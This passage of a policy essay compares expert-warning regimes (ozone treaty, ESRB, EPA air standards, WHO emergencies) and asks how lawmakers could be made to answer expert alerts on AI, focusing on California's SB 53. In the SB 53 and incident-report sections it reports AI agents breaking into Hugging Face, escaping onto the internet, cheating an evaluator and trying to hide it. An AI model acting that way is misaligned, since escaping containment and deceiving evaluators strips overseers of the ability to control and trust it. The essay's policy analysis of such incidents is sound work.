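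I think both views are partly right, because having substitutes explains why governments were willing to vote for deep cuts, and the procedure explains why the cuts became binding within months. Without substitutes, an adjustment clause would probably have led to fewer votes for cuts and more exemptions, as it did with methyl bromide.

### "Act or explain" in European finance

After the 2008 financial crisis, the EU created the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) to watch for dangers to the financial system as a whole. Under *Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010* (2010), the board issues warnings about significant risks, recommends remedies and monitors the follow-up.

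The ESRB is less independent of governments than the EU's AI panel. The regulation lists 37 voting members, and 27 of them represent national central banks or similar authorities, while only three come from the ESRB's scientific committee. Members may not take instructions or hold a post in a national government or the financial industry. At least 25 must attend a normal vote. If exactly 25 attend and all vote, 13 votes are enough to adopt a confidential warning, but publishing that warning or adopting a recommendation takes 17.

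Recipients must respond to the ESRB's recommendations but not to its warnings. According to the ESRB's *Recommendations*, the board can address a recommendation to the EU, a member state, the Commission or a supervisor, and checks compliance through an "act or explain" mechanism. Each recommendation sets a deadline, and the recipient must report what it has done or justify doing nothing. If the ESRB finds the justification inadequate, it imposes no fine but informs the recipient and the Council, and the European Parliament can question the board's chair about a public recommendation.

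Housing shows most clearly how this works. In November 2016 the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) published warnings to eight countries where household debt or house prices looked dangerous. In September 2019 it sent recommendations to six of them because their policies still didn't fully address the risk.

Luxembourg's parliament passed a law in December 2019 allowing limits on mortgages, and the limits applied from January 2021. The ESRB also asked the Netherlands to lower its own limit, which let buyers borrow the full value of a home. The Dutch government kept the limit, largely because lowering it would have made it harder for people to buy a first home. That is a legitimate use of "explain", since the ESRB's job is financial stability and a government also has to consider whether people can afford housing.

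The ESRB warned Austria in 2016, and Austria relied on non-binding guidance to its banks. The ESRB published a follow-up recommendation in February 2022, and Austria introduced binding limits that August. The limits capped loans at 90% of the home's value and repayments at 40% of the borrower's income. Austria let them lapse in mid-2025.

Austria took almost six years to introduce binding limits after the warning, but only six months after the recommendation. This fits the idea that a duty to respond speeds up action, but doesn't prove it. The ESRB sends recommendations when a risk has grown, so the national authorities also had more reason to act in 2022. Luxembourg was already working on its law when its recommendation arrived. It is also hard to show that the limits prevented a crisis, because rising interest rates cooled housing markets across Europe from 2022.

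The procedure can also be slow. The ESRB adopted a recommendation on bank funding in 2012 and sent the Council the responses, with its assessment of them, in March 2017 (ESRB, 2017). Checking responses also takes staff time away from the board's other work. The ESRB (2025) counted around 90 tasks that EU laws had given it on top of those in its founding regulation, and was scoring them to decide which it might drop.

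### American air quality standards

The United States has the strongest of the four arrangements on paper. Under the Clean Air Act (U.S. Code, 2011), the head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must review the national limits on common air pollutants every five years and make whatever revisions "may be appropriate". The EPA must also appoint an independent committee of seven, including a physician, a member of the National Academy of Sciences and someone from a state air pollution agency. The committee must do its own review of the limits every five years and recommend changes. If the EPA's proposal differs in an important respect from the committee's advice, the EPA must explain why, and people who disagree can challenge the final decision in court.

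The committee worked quietly for nearly 30 years before it sharply criticized several EPA decisions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Air Quality Standards and Sound Science*. One was the limit on ground-level ozone, which damages the lungs. The committee had unanimously recommended a limit between 60 and 70 parts per billion, but in March 2008 the EPA set it at 75. The next month, the committee's members wrote to the agency that they didn't consider this sufficiently protective.

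States and health groups sued. The court paused the case after the Obama administration promised to reconsider, and in January 2010 the EPA proposed a limit in the committee's range. President Obama told the agency to withdraw the proposal in September 2011, citing the burden of regulation on a recovering economy. The lawsuit resumed, and in July 2013 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the limit of 75 for protecting health but sent back a separate limit meant to protect plants and the environment.

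By then the next five-year review was overdue. Campaigners sued again, and a judge ordered the EPA to finish the review by 1 October 2015. On that date it set the limit at 70, the top of the range the committee had recommended before the 2008 decision. The first Trump administration kept 70 in 2020. The Biden administration began to reconsider the limit, then made that work part of a new review in 2023.

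The limit took more than seven years, two presidents and two lawsuits to reach the committee's range. It got there because outsiders could enforce a deadline. The duty to explain had not been enough, because the court accepted the EPA's explanation.

In 2006 the committee wanted the yearly limit on fine soot particles cut from 15 micrograms per cubic metre of air to 13 or 14, but the EPA left it at 15. In 2009 the same appeals court found that the agency hadn't adequately explained why 15 was enough, and in 2012 the EPA lowered the limit to 12. In the ozone case, by contrast, the judges thought the committee hadn't made clear how much of its advice was science and how much was a policy judgement about acceptable risk, a distinction expert bodies have to make if they want their advice to hold up in court.

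The soot limit has since tested whether the system can withstand a hostile government. The Allegheny Front's *What a court ruling on upholding a Biden-era air quality standard means* (2026) reports that the first Trump administration left the limit at 12 in 2020 and the Biden administration cut it to 9 in 2024. Industry groups and Republican-led states sued, and the EPA joined them after President Trump returned to office. In a statement in Orlando Advocate's *Court Upholds Life-Saving National Soot Air Quality Standard*, the groups that defended the limit claim that the agency never disputed the science behind it. On 26 June 2026 the appeals court upheld the limit and ruled that the EPA may not weigh costs when it decides how much soot is safe.

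According to the National Law Review's *EPA's Lower PM2.5 NAAQS Survives D.C. Circuit Review* (2026), the ruling ended the agency's attempt to get rid of the limit, and companies seeking certain permits for large new plants already had to meet it. The effect on existing pollution depends on the EPA deciding which areas fail the standard. The agency normally has two years to do this, and it missed the deadline. SEJ's *EPA Violated Key Soot Standard in Clean Air Act, Court Rules* (2026) reports that a federal judge found in July that the EPA had broken the law. Jones (2026), in *EPA Air Standards and Public Health Risks*, gives the new deadline as 6 February 2027.

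An air monitor near a steel company's coke works in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, averaged 11.6 micrograms, which is within the old limit but well above the new one. The reading is not in dispute, but the authorities there don't have to plan how to clean up the air until the EPA designates the area. In 2024 the EPA estimated that the new limit would prevent 4,500 premature deaths in 2032.

According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Urges Supreme Court Review of EPA’s Air Rule* (2026), business groups and 25 states asked the Supreme Court in August to review the ruling. They argue that the Biden administration bypassed the review process Congress required. The complaint has some basis, since the next review wasn't due until 2025, but the law lets the EPA revise a limit early.

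### Emergency declarations at the WHO

The World Health Organization (WHO) can declare a public health emergency of international concern under the International Health Regulations, which bind 196 countries. The Director-General decides whether to declare one, with advice from an emergency committee of outside experts. WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) defines such an emergency as an extraordinary event that puts other countries at risk through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated response. It also defines the temporary recommendations that follow as "non-binding advice".

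The regulations require a country to give its scientific reasons only when it goes beyond the WHO's advice in a way that significantly disrupts travel or trade, for example by closing its border. A country that ignores the advice and does nothing does not have to explain why.

The committee first met on 25 April 2009, and the Director-General declared an emergency over swine flu the same day. In June the WHO declared a pandemic. Governments ordered large quantities of vaccine, but the illness proved milder than many had feared. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe accused the WHO of exaggerating the danger, and the *British Medical Journal* reported that experts behind earlier WHO guidance on flu drugs had taken money from the drugs' manufacturers. The WHO had kept the committee's membership secret to protect members from pressure, so outsiders could not check them for conflicts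 of interest. An independent review in 2011 found no evidence that companies had influenced the decisions but criticised the secrecy. Later estimates of first-year deaths ranged from about 150,000 to 575,000, so the alarm had some basis.

Five years later the WHO was too slow to declare an emergency over Ebola. It learned of the outbreak in Guinea in March 2014, and in June the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières called the epidemic out of control. According to WHO's *Ebola Virus Disease in West Africa (2014-2015) IHR Emergency Committee*, the committee first met in August, and the Director-General declared an emergency on 8 August. By then countries had reported 1,711 cases. The epidemic eventually infected more than 28,000 people and killed more than 11,000. In 2015 an independent panel criticised the delay. In internal emails, officials had worried that a declaration would anger the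 affected governments and hurt their economies. Memories of 2009 may also have made people cautious, though this is hard to prove.

The committee hesitated again in 2019, during an Ebola outbreak in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo. It had already met twice when cases appeared in Uganda. Global Times' *DR Congo Ebola outbreak not considered health emergency of int'l concern* reports that at its third meeting, in June, the committee called the outbreak an emergency for the country and the region, but not an international one. According to WHO's *Ebola Virus Disease in the Democratic Republic of the Congo*, the Director-General declared an emergency only after the fourth meeting, on 17 July. The committee had to judge whether vague criteria applied, and it repeatedly found reasons to wait.

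On 17 May 2026, the WHO Director-General declared an emergency over a rare type of Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda before convening the committee, which met two days later and agreed. According to WHO (2026), no Director-General had done this before. At the time of the declaration, the Congolese province of Ituri had 8 confirmed and 246 suspected cases, according to TimesLIVE's *WHO declares Ebola outbreak in DRC, Uganda health emergency of international concern* (2026).

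The early alarm didn't stop the epidemic. By 17 November, WHO (2026) had recorded more than 11,000 cases and 5,400 deaths. The virus had circulated for some time before anyone detected it, no approved vaccine existed for this type, and fighting in Ituri had displaced over 100,000 people in the previous two months. WHO released $3.9 million from its contingency fund in the first days. It was short of money, with a budget about 21% smaller after the United States announced its withdrawal and donors made cuts, according to The Straits Times' *Ebola and hantavirus outbreaks sign of our ‘dangerous’ times* (2026).

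Uganda received the same alarm and did much better. WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) reports no new cases there after 16 July. Uganda had far fewer cases at the start and no war in the affected area, so the comparison is imperfect. Still, it suggests that a warning's value depends on whether the authority receiving it has the means to respond.

Some people involved think an emergency declaration comes too late almost by definition. *Declaring A Health Emergency Is A 'Signal Of Failure'* (Cullinan, 2026) reports on a review of mpox, a viral disease that the WHO declared an emergency in 2022 and again in 2024. The review's author, Els Torreele, said that by 2023 case numbers were rising and a new variant was spreading, but nobody really listened until the second declaration. Wealthy countries had vaccines after the first declaration, while the Democratic Republic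 of the Congo, at the centre of the outbreak, had none.

A declaration also doesn't change the rules, and changing them has taken years. The WHO declared COVID-19 an international emergency in January 2020. According to allAfrica's *Six Years After Covid-19's Global Alarm*, countries adopted a new pandemic agreement in May 2025, and amendments to the existing International Health Regulations came into force that September. In May 2026, countries were still arguing about an annex that the agreement needs before anyone can sign it.

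### Which features led to results?

| Arrangement | Who gives the warning | Who must answer | By when | What happens if nobody does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | Expert assessment panels | The parties, who must review their controls but may leave them unchanged | At least every four years | The existing controls stay in force |
| European Systemic Risk Board | The board, by vote | Whoever receives a recommendation; nobody has to answer a warning | The date in each recommendation | The board tells the Council, and Parliament can hold a hearing |
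| US air quality standards | The independent science committee | The head of the EPA | Every five years | Anyone affected can sue, and a judge can set a new date |
| WHO emergencies | The emergency committee, through the Director-General | Nobody | No deadline | Nothing in law |

The two arrangements with the clearest results, on ozone and air pollution, both start from a number already set in law, so experts only have to show that the number should change. In the other two, the authority has to decide each time whether there is a problem and what kind of measure to take, which gives it more room to delay.

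Fixed review dates helped, although authorities often missed them. The EPA was late with its ozone review and with its list of areas that fail the soot limit, and both times a judge set a new deadline. Without a court to enforce them, the deadlines would probably have slipped further.

Written reasons were useful when an outsider could test them. A court rejected the EPA's reasons on soot but accepted its reasons on ozone, so the agency had to take the risk of losing seriously. The ESRB judges the reasons it receives, but if it finds them inadequate it can only report that. The EU's AI Office doesn't have to tell the AI panel why it closed an alert, so the panel may have no reasons to test.

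Responses to expert findings were rarely both fast and legally binding. The WHO can raise an alarm within days because its advice binds nobody, while the EPA takes years to set limits because companies have to obey them. The ozone treaty came closest to combining speed with legal force, by restricting its fast procedure to chemicals that every party had already agreed to control.

### Where AI differs

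Air pollution rules set limits in micrograms per cubic metre, and the ozone treaty sets them in tonnes weighted by each chemical's ozone-depleting potential. The closest equivalent in AI law is training computation, which only loosely tracks what a model can do. The treaty's parties could update a chemical's potential when the science improved because scientists broadly agreed on what they were measuring. AI specialists don't yet agree on how to measure persuasion, let alone control.

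Independent evidence is also harder to get for AI, because the best evidence about a model's behaviour is in its developer's logs. Scientists can detect CFC-11 emissions by sampling the air, even when producers conceal them. In 2018 they reported from such samples that emissions had been rising for several years, although countries were reporting almost no production. Later work traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the Chinese authorities cracked down.

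AI also changes much faster than the things these arrangements regulate. The chemistry of CFCs was the same in 1995 as in 1987. The computation needed for a given AI ability, however, is estimated to fall by at least a factor of three a year, which would amount to a factor of 81 over the four years between two ozone assessments. A five-year review cycle like the EPA's would allow even more change.

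Gradual disempowerment adds a problem that none of the four has had to face in full, since no instrument measures how much influence people have lost. Financial risk is the closest parallel, because it builds up across many institutions that may each look sound, and no single measurement captures it. The law requires the ESRB to develop a "risk dashboard", a common set of indicators, and allows it to address a warning to a whole country. But bank supervisors can already demand the data for such a dashboard, and economists have studied past crashes to learn which indicators matter, while there is no past case of AI disempowerment to study.

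The argument about substitutes also looks less encouraging here. If a regulator banned one dangerous model, its users could often switch to a competitor's, much as refrigerator makers switched coolants. A public office that has stopped checking its software's recommendations would mostly have to replace the software with people's time. The housing clerk would need almost 17 hours to spend five minutes on each of the 200 applicants on her daily list. The office would have to hire at least two more people, and its managers would probably argue for an exemption.

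## What could make lawmakers answer an expert warning on AI?

California passed a law on advanced AI less than four months after an expert group reported on the subject, although nothing required the state to act on the report. This is the clearest case so far of lawmakers following AI experts' advice, though they adopted only part of it.

### From a veto to a statute

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener on models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm and hire an independent auditor every year, and a new state board would have overseen them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. His *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) objected that rules for only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised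 models might be just as dangerous, and that the bill ignored whether a system was making critical decisions or running in a high-risk setting. Newsom agreed that the state couldn't wait for a catastrophe, but he wanted any law to rest on "an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI.

When Newsom announced the veto, he said he was working on this with Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, and other researchers (Axios, *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill*, 2024). Li led the working group with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley. They published a draft of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in March 2025 and the final version on 17 June. They took no position on any particular bill.

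Wiener had introduced a new bill, SB 53, in January. According to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, he amended it to include the group's findings the month after the report came out. The Senate had passed an earlier version 37 to 0, and LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records a vote of 29 to 8 for the final text on 13 September. The bill became law on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto of SB 1047.

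The Californian experts had advantages that the EU and UN panels lack. The governor had asked for their findings and had said publicly that a law needed that kind of evidence, so he could hardly ignore them. A bill was already moving through the legislature, which had voted for stricter rules the year before. Few legislators probably needed persuading that AI should be regulated, so the report helped more by giving them an idea of what the governor would sign.

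### What the law took from the report

The legislature credits the working group with "sound principles for policy in artificial intelligence" in the text of the law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The table compares the group's advice with the law.

| Subject | The working group's report | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety practices | Developers should disclose how they assess and reduce risks | Developers with revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it |
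| Outside testing | Essential, and researchers who test models need legal protection | Large developers must disclose how far they used outside evaluators; researchers get no protection |
| Incidents | Mandatory reports from developers, voluntary ones from users | Developers must report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; anyone else may report |
| Whistleblowers | Protection could extend to contractors and to conduct that breaks no law | Covers dangerous conduct that breaks no law, but only for employees who handle safety risks |
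| Thresholds | Lawmakers need ways to change both the numbers and the metrics | A state agency recommends new definitions every year |

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) lists the cuts that legislators made to satisfy opponents. They dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and took contractors out of the whistleblower rules. They also removed the attorney general's power to change, by regulation, which developers the law covers. Instead, they gave the Department of Technology, which oversees the state's IT projects, the job of recommending changes.

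The law also kept the compute threshold Newsom had criticised in SB 1047. It covers only models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, although the legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies might one day pose catastrophic risks too.

It is unclear whether OpenAI's July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face counts as a "critical safety incident" under SB 53. The law lists four kinds, and three require death, injury or a catastrophe. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test meant to provoke deception, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. The break-in may qualify, because OpenAI was testing hacking and, according to the UN panel, the agents cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. But OpenAI would make that judgement first, and it could argue that the break-in did not come close to a catastrophe,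 which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage from a single incident.

The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* defends this approach, arguing that disclosure and incident reports should give policymakers what they need to refine the law later. That is reasonable if the reports include near misses. But the legislature narrowed several categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, so it may learn little before harm occurs.

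Neither the report nor the law deals with gradual disempowerment. The working group left out AI's effects on work, and a slow loss of influence isn't a "single incident" under the law.

### The yearly report on definitions

Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code, which SB 53 added, requires the Department of Technology to assess recent evidence by 1 January 2027 and every year after, then advise the legislature on whether the law needs new definitions of a frontier model, of a developer of such models and of a large developer, and what they should be. The department must consider federal and international thresholds and the views of academics, companies, open-source developers and governments. It must also consider whether developers can tell early that the law covers them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Those last three criteria closely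 follow the working group's report.

To prepare for the first report, the California Department of Technology collected public comments through an online form until the start of June 2026 and planned information sessions. The state's register of agency reports lists the deadline under *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* and showed nothing filed by August.

One problem for the department is how to treat companies that adapt someone else's model. Lawfare gives the example of Airbnb, which relies heavily on the Chinese model Qwen. If the law counts all the computation that ever went into a model, Airbnb might become a frontier developer by adjusting Qwen for customer service. If it doesn't, companies could deploy models near the frontier with little oversight. Lawfare suggests counting all the computation but limiting which companies qualify as developers.

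A bigger problem is that the law directs the department to keep the definition of a frontier model "at the frontier", and the frontier moves up. The working group estimated that training computation for the leading models grows about fourfold a year. To follow them, the threshold would have to rise from $10^{26}$ to $4 \times 10^{26}$ in a year. But the computation needed for a given ability falls by at least a factor of three each year, so to keep covering models as capable as today's, the threshold would have to fall to about $3.3 \times 10^{25}$. After one year, the two thresholds would differ by a factor of about 12. The department could follow its instructions exactly and still recommend a change that exempts models as dangerous as the ones that led to the law.

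The department's mandate doesn't cover the definitions of "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident", where the larger gaps are. Nothing in the law requires the legislature to debate the recommendations, vote on them or explain why it has ignored them. The same is true of the advice that Newsom ordered from a second expert group in September 2026.

### Proposals from scientists and legislators

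On 13 October 2026 about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, published an open letter calling for an international body to oversee AI systems capable of cyberattacks. The body would set standards for containing such systems and keep a registry of significant security incidents, which should eventually become public, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. The scientists also want developers to keep frontier models off external networks at first and to accept independent oversight, because they don't think voluntary commitments are enough.

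According to BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, David Lie, a University of Toronto professor who signed the letter, said the group wrote it after talking to people in both AI and security. The signatories blamed the models for only part of the problem, and *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI* quotes them describing some incidents as "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices". Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, didn't sign. He argues that the incidents were mainly engineering failures, which is close to what the signatories concede, but he doesn't share their wider fears.

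Scientists had asked for something similar two years earlier, before any of these incidents, in a letter proposing an international body that would make states adopt model registration, disclosure and "tripwires" (Fortune, 2024). In September 2025, more than 200 scientists and politicians called for an international agreement on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026 (Jackson, 2025).

Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, has suggested an international "technology stability board" that would regulate the testing and release of models and collect incident reports. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body that would develop benchmarks for AI risks with help from the US government, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). In July employees of AI companies signed a call for internationally coordinated tools for slowing development. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told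 Fortune (2026) that the signatories he had talked to wanted a pause to be possible but didn't want one now.

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require frontier companies to keep the technical ability to shut down their models in an emergency. According to Lieu's office, Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would require developers of the most advanced models to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the federal government.

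Most of these proposals would produce more information about dangerous models or more control over them. They would do much less to ensure that a legislature responds when experts find that a rule has stopped working. To ensure a response, lawmakers would need to change how expert advice reaches them.

### Making an authority reply

The simplest change is to publish each expert alert and give the authority a deadline for a reasoned public reply. The Commission could do this for the EU panel by amending its 2025 regulation with the member states' approval. For example, it could give itself three months to answer from the day an alert arrives, so that asking questions no longer resets the deadline.

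California already imposes a similar duty on companies. A large developer that makes a material change to its safety framework must publish the new version within 30 days and justify the change. If it removes passages to protect secrets, it must explain why and keep the full text for five years. A legislature could apply the same rules to an agency's reply and to the published version of an alert. Before publishing details of a weakness that attackers could exploit, the experts could warn the companies that can fix it.

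If a duty to reply fails, it will probably be because the replies are empty. An authority could meet every deadline by writing that it takes the matter seriously and will continue to monitor it. Under "act or explain" in European finance, the board that made the recommendation at least assesses the answer. A stricter version would require the authority to state what evidence would change its mind. If a ministry replied that it would act once officials missed more than half of the errors planted in their case files, researchers would know what to measure.

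Legislatures are harder to bind than agencies. A parliament can adopt a rule that it will debate every alert, but it can also set the rule aside, and courts are usually reluctant to interfere. A duty to respond to alerts would probably work better on a body like the Commission, which can propose legislation.

### Who may raise an alert, and about what

An EU alert currently needs the support of 31 of the panel's 60 members. The law could let a minority, say 12 members, issue its own alert, which would oblige the authority only to reply. This would help specialists whose colleagues abstain because the subject is outside their field.

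A low threshold could also lead to many alerts from factions, including members who think the rules are too strict. A quota would limit this. If each of the 60 members could sign two minority alerts a year, and each alert needed 12 signatures, the panel could issue at most 10 a year. Minority alerts would still make disagreement public, and officials might cite the missing signatures as a reason to do nothing. Letting the other members attach a short comment would at least show whether they disagreed or didn't know.

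An alert that has to name one provider is of little use to either a minority or a majority. A broader alert could describe a pattern across many models or an effect on society, such as officials in several countries approving AI recommendations without reading the files. The working group's report supports part of this idea. It suggests that thresholds can depend on a model's impact, including its use in employment, housing or criminal justice, as well as on training cost. It also proposes that companies that host models regularly publish figures on how people use them, since developers averaged just 15% for transparency about this in a 2024 index.

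A broad alert can easily end up with nobody responsible for it. The AI Office could send it to the member states, which could pass it to their housing ministries, which could answer that the software meets every requirement. To prevent this, the law would have to name a single official who must reply, and require the experts to specify something measurable and the level that worries them. That would rule out alerts about the general direction of society, but an authority couldn't do much with those anyway.

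### Access to incident reports and company data

Experts would notice more if they received incident reports directly. In California the reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, which may share them with other agencies. The reports are exempt from the public records law. From 2027 the office will send the legislature and the governor an anonymised summary each year. The Department of Technology has no right to see the original reports, even though they could show that the definitions it reviews leave out dangerous models.

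*AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes a much wider duty. Developers would have to notify the government within 24 hours of any event that weakens a claim in their documented case that a system is safe for national security. If OpenAI had claimed in such a case that its models couldn't reach the internet, it would have had to report the escape that one of its teams saw in late May, seven weeks before the Hugging Face break-in became public.

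That duty depends on the company realising what it has seen, which OpenAI's leaders didn't. Companies may also prefer not to look. The working group notes that compliance can be low even where reporting is compulsory, as with reactions to vaccines, and that very broad criteria can make important reports hard to find among trivial ones. It recommends starting with a narrow definition and widening it as reports come in. SB 53 starts with a narrow definition, but only the legislature can widen it.

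Separating the people who collect reports from the people who punish could improve compliance. In American aviation, NASA collects confidential safety reports on behalf of the regulator. An AI safety institute could do the same, though this would shield a company that keeps making the same mistake. Outside researchers would still be important. According to El Cronista, speakers at a conference alongside the UN General Assembly in September said that independent researchers, not the AI companies, had discovered breaches in Australia's public healthcare system.

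### Rules with a date attached

A stronger option would let an expert finding trigger a temporary rule. Suppose two-thirds of a panel found that developers' test environments were leaking. The regulator would then have to order every developer to isolate hacking tests from outside networks, and the order would lapse after 12 months unless lawmakers confirmed it. Lawmakers would have to decide within the year, because the order would visibly end if they did nothing.

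Opponents would then only need to delay the vote, and a company might wait out the year instead of rebuilding its test systems. Temporary rules can also become permanent without much scrutiny. In 2018 the US Drug Enforcement Administration put a whole class of fentanyl-related chemicals under its strictest controls for two years, and Congress extended the measure many times before making it permanent in 2025. A 12-month rule would suit a problem like a leaking test environment better than a slow decline in officials' care, which takes years to measure.

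More than 1,000 experts and public figures proposed the opposite default in October 2025. They wanted a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that outperforms people at nearly every mental task, until there was "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that developers could do it safely. Expert disagreement would keep such a ban in force, so a small group of sceptics could prolong it indefinitely. The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* notes that the same organisers' 2023 call for a six-month pause had no effect on the industry's pace.

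A fixed review date requires less of lawmakers, and both California and the EU already have one. Such reviews can become a routine that changes nothing. Lawmakers could let experts bring the next review forward when a finding is urgent, perhaps if two-thirds of a panel's members agree. The ozone treaty also gave its parties a quick way to adopt a review's recommendations. California has no equivalent, so a new definition has to pass as an ordinary bill.

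Lawmakers could avoid the yearly vote by writing the adjustment into the law. If $T_n$ is this year's compute threshold and $r_n$ is the experts' estimate of how many times less computation a given ability needs after a year, then

$$T_{n+1} = \frac{T_n}{r_n}$$

If the threshold starts at $10^{26}$ operations, an estimate of 3 would lower it to about $3.3 \times 10^{25}$, and an estimate of 60 would lower it to about $1.7 \times 10^{24}$. With published estimates that far apart, the choice of $r_n$ would decide how many companies the law covers, and lobbyists would focus on the people who choose it. A rule that the threshold can't fall by more than half in a year would limit the damage from a bad estimate, but it would be too slow to keep up with even the lowest estimate.

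### Unelected experts

The most serious objection to all these options is that voters don't choose the members of an expert panel and can't remove them. If a finding can force an authority to act, the panel gains influence over which problems politicians deal with first. This is awkward for anyone worried about gradual disempowerment, because moving decisions from elected politicians to a committee is itself a way for most people to lose influence.

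The democratic objection mostly doesn't apply to a duty to reply, because the authority still decides and voters learn of a warning that officials might otherwise have shelved. A temporary rule is harder to defend, since companies would have to obey it before any elected body had voted on it. Its supporters could answer that the legislature creates the procedure, can repeal it and has the final vote within a year. Legislators don't always object to delegation for democratic reasons. California's legislature removed the attorney general's power over the definitions from SB 53, even though Californians elect their attorney general.

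Experts can measure how many wrong AI recommendations a housing official catches, but they have no special authority on how many missed errors a society should tolerate. Lawmakers could set that level themselves, for instance by requiring officials to catch at least 70% of planted errors, and leave experts to report which offices fall short.

Bengio signed the call for a ban on superintelligence and wrote alongside his signature that the public needs "a much stronger say" in such decisions, according to BetaKit's *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton join global call*. The call sensibly made public support a separate condition from scientific consensus, although measuring public support could be as contentious as measuring risk.

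### Loyalties and false alarms

Experts often have ties to a company or a cause. Li had publicly criticised SB 1047 before Newsom asked her to help work out what should replace it, as Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* reports. Bengio and Maria Ressa, who co-chair the UN panel, signed the 2025 call for red lines. Nicolas Moës, the EU panel's vice-chair, runs The Future Society, one of the groups that publicly urged the Commission to use all its enforcement powers.

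These ties give opponents an easy way to dismiss a warning, but a panel without people who have them would know much less about frontier models. Li's group recommended incident reports and whistleblower protection despite her views, and its reviewers included Bengio, whose views differ from hers. Appointing members with opposing views and publishing how each one voted would probably do more good than looking for people with no views.

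Panels will also raise false alarms, since even skilled experts are often wrong about rare problems. The harm depends on what an alarm sets off. If answering one minority alert took two officials a month, 10 alerts a year would take 20 months of work, less than two full-time jobs in an AI Office of more than 140 people. A company could be hurt more, because customers might leave after a published alert that later turned out to be wrong. The greater danger is that officials stop reading alerts carefully after answering several mistaken ones. Publishing a record of which warnings proved right would help, though a warning about gradual social change might take a decade to confirm.

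### Governments that oppose regulation

Some governments may refuse to regulate regardless of the evidence. President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that he rejected any "globalist scheme" for regulating AI, and his administration has preferred a voluntary accord with the companies. A government with that view could answer every alert on time and refuse every recommendation, or it could repeal the duty to reply.

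Other jurisdictions can still act. At the September conference, Moës argued that rules in California and the EU already force multinational companies to adapt their models worldwide, because training a separate version for each market would cost too much. That is plausible for training, but a company can switch off features or delay a release in one region. Federal lawmakers could also override California's SB 53, which doesn't apply where federal law pre-empts it or where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract.

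Governments do change their positions, however. Moran has introduced a bill to make incident reports compulsory even though his party controls the White House. On 11 October the Trump administration lifted its block on American companies giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to their models, about a month after the press first reported that the institute had gone without early access to one. A duty to reply would be useful even if every reply were a refusal, because the reasons would be on record when the administration or the evidence changed.
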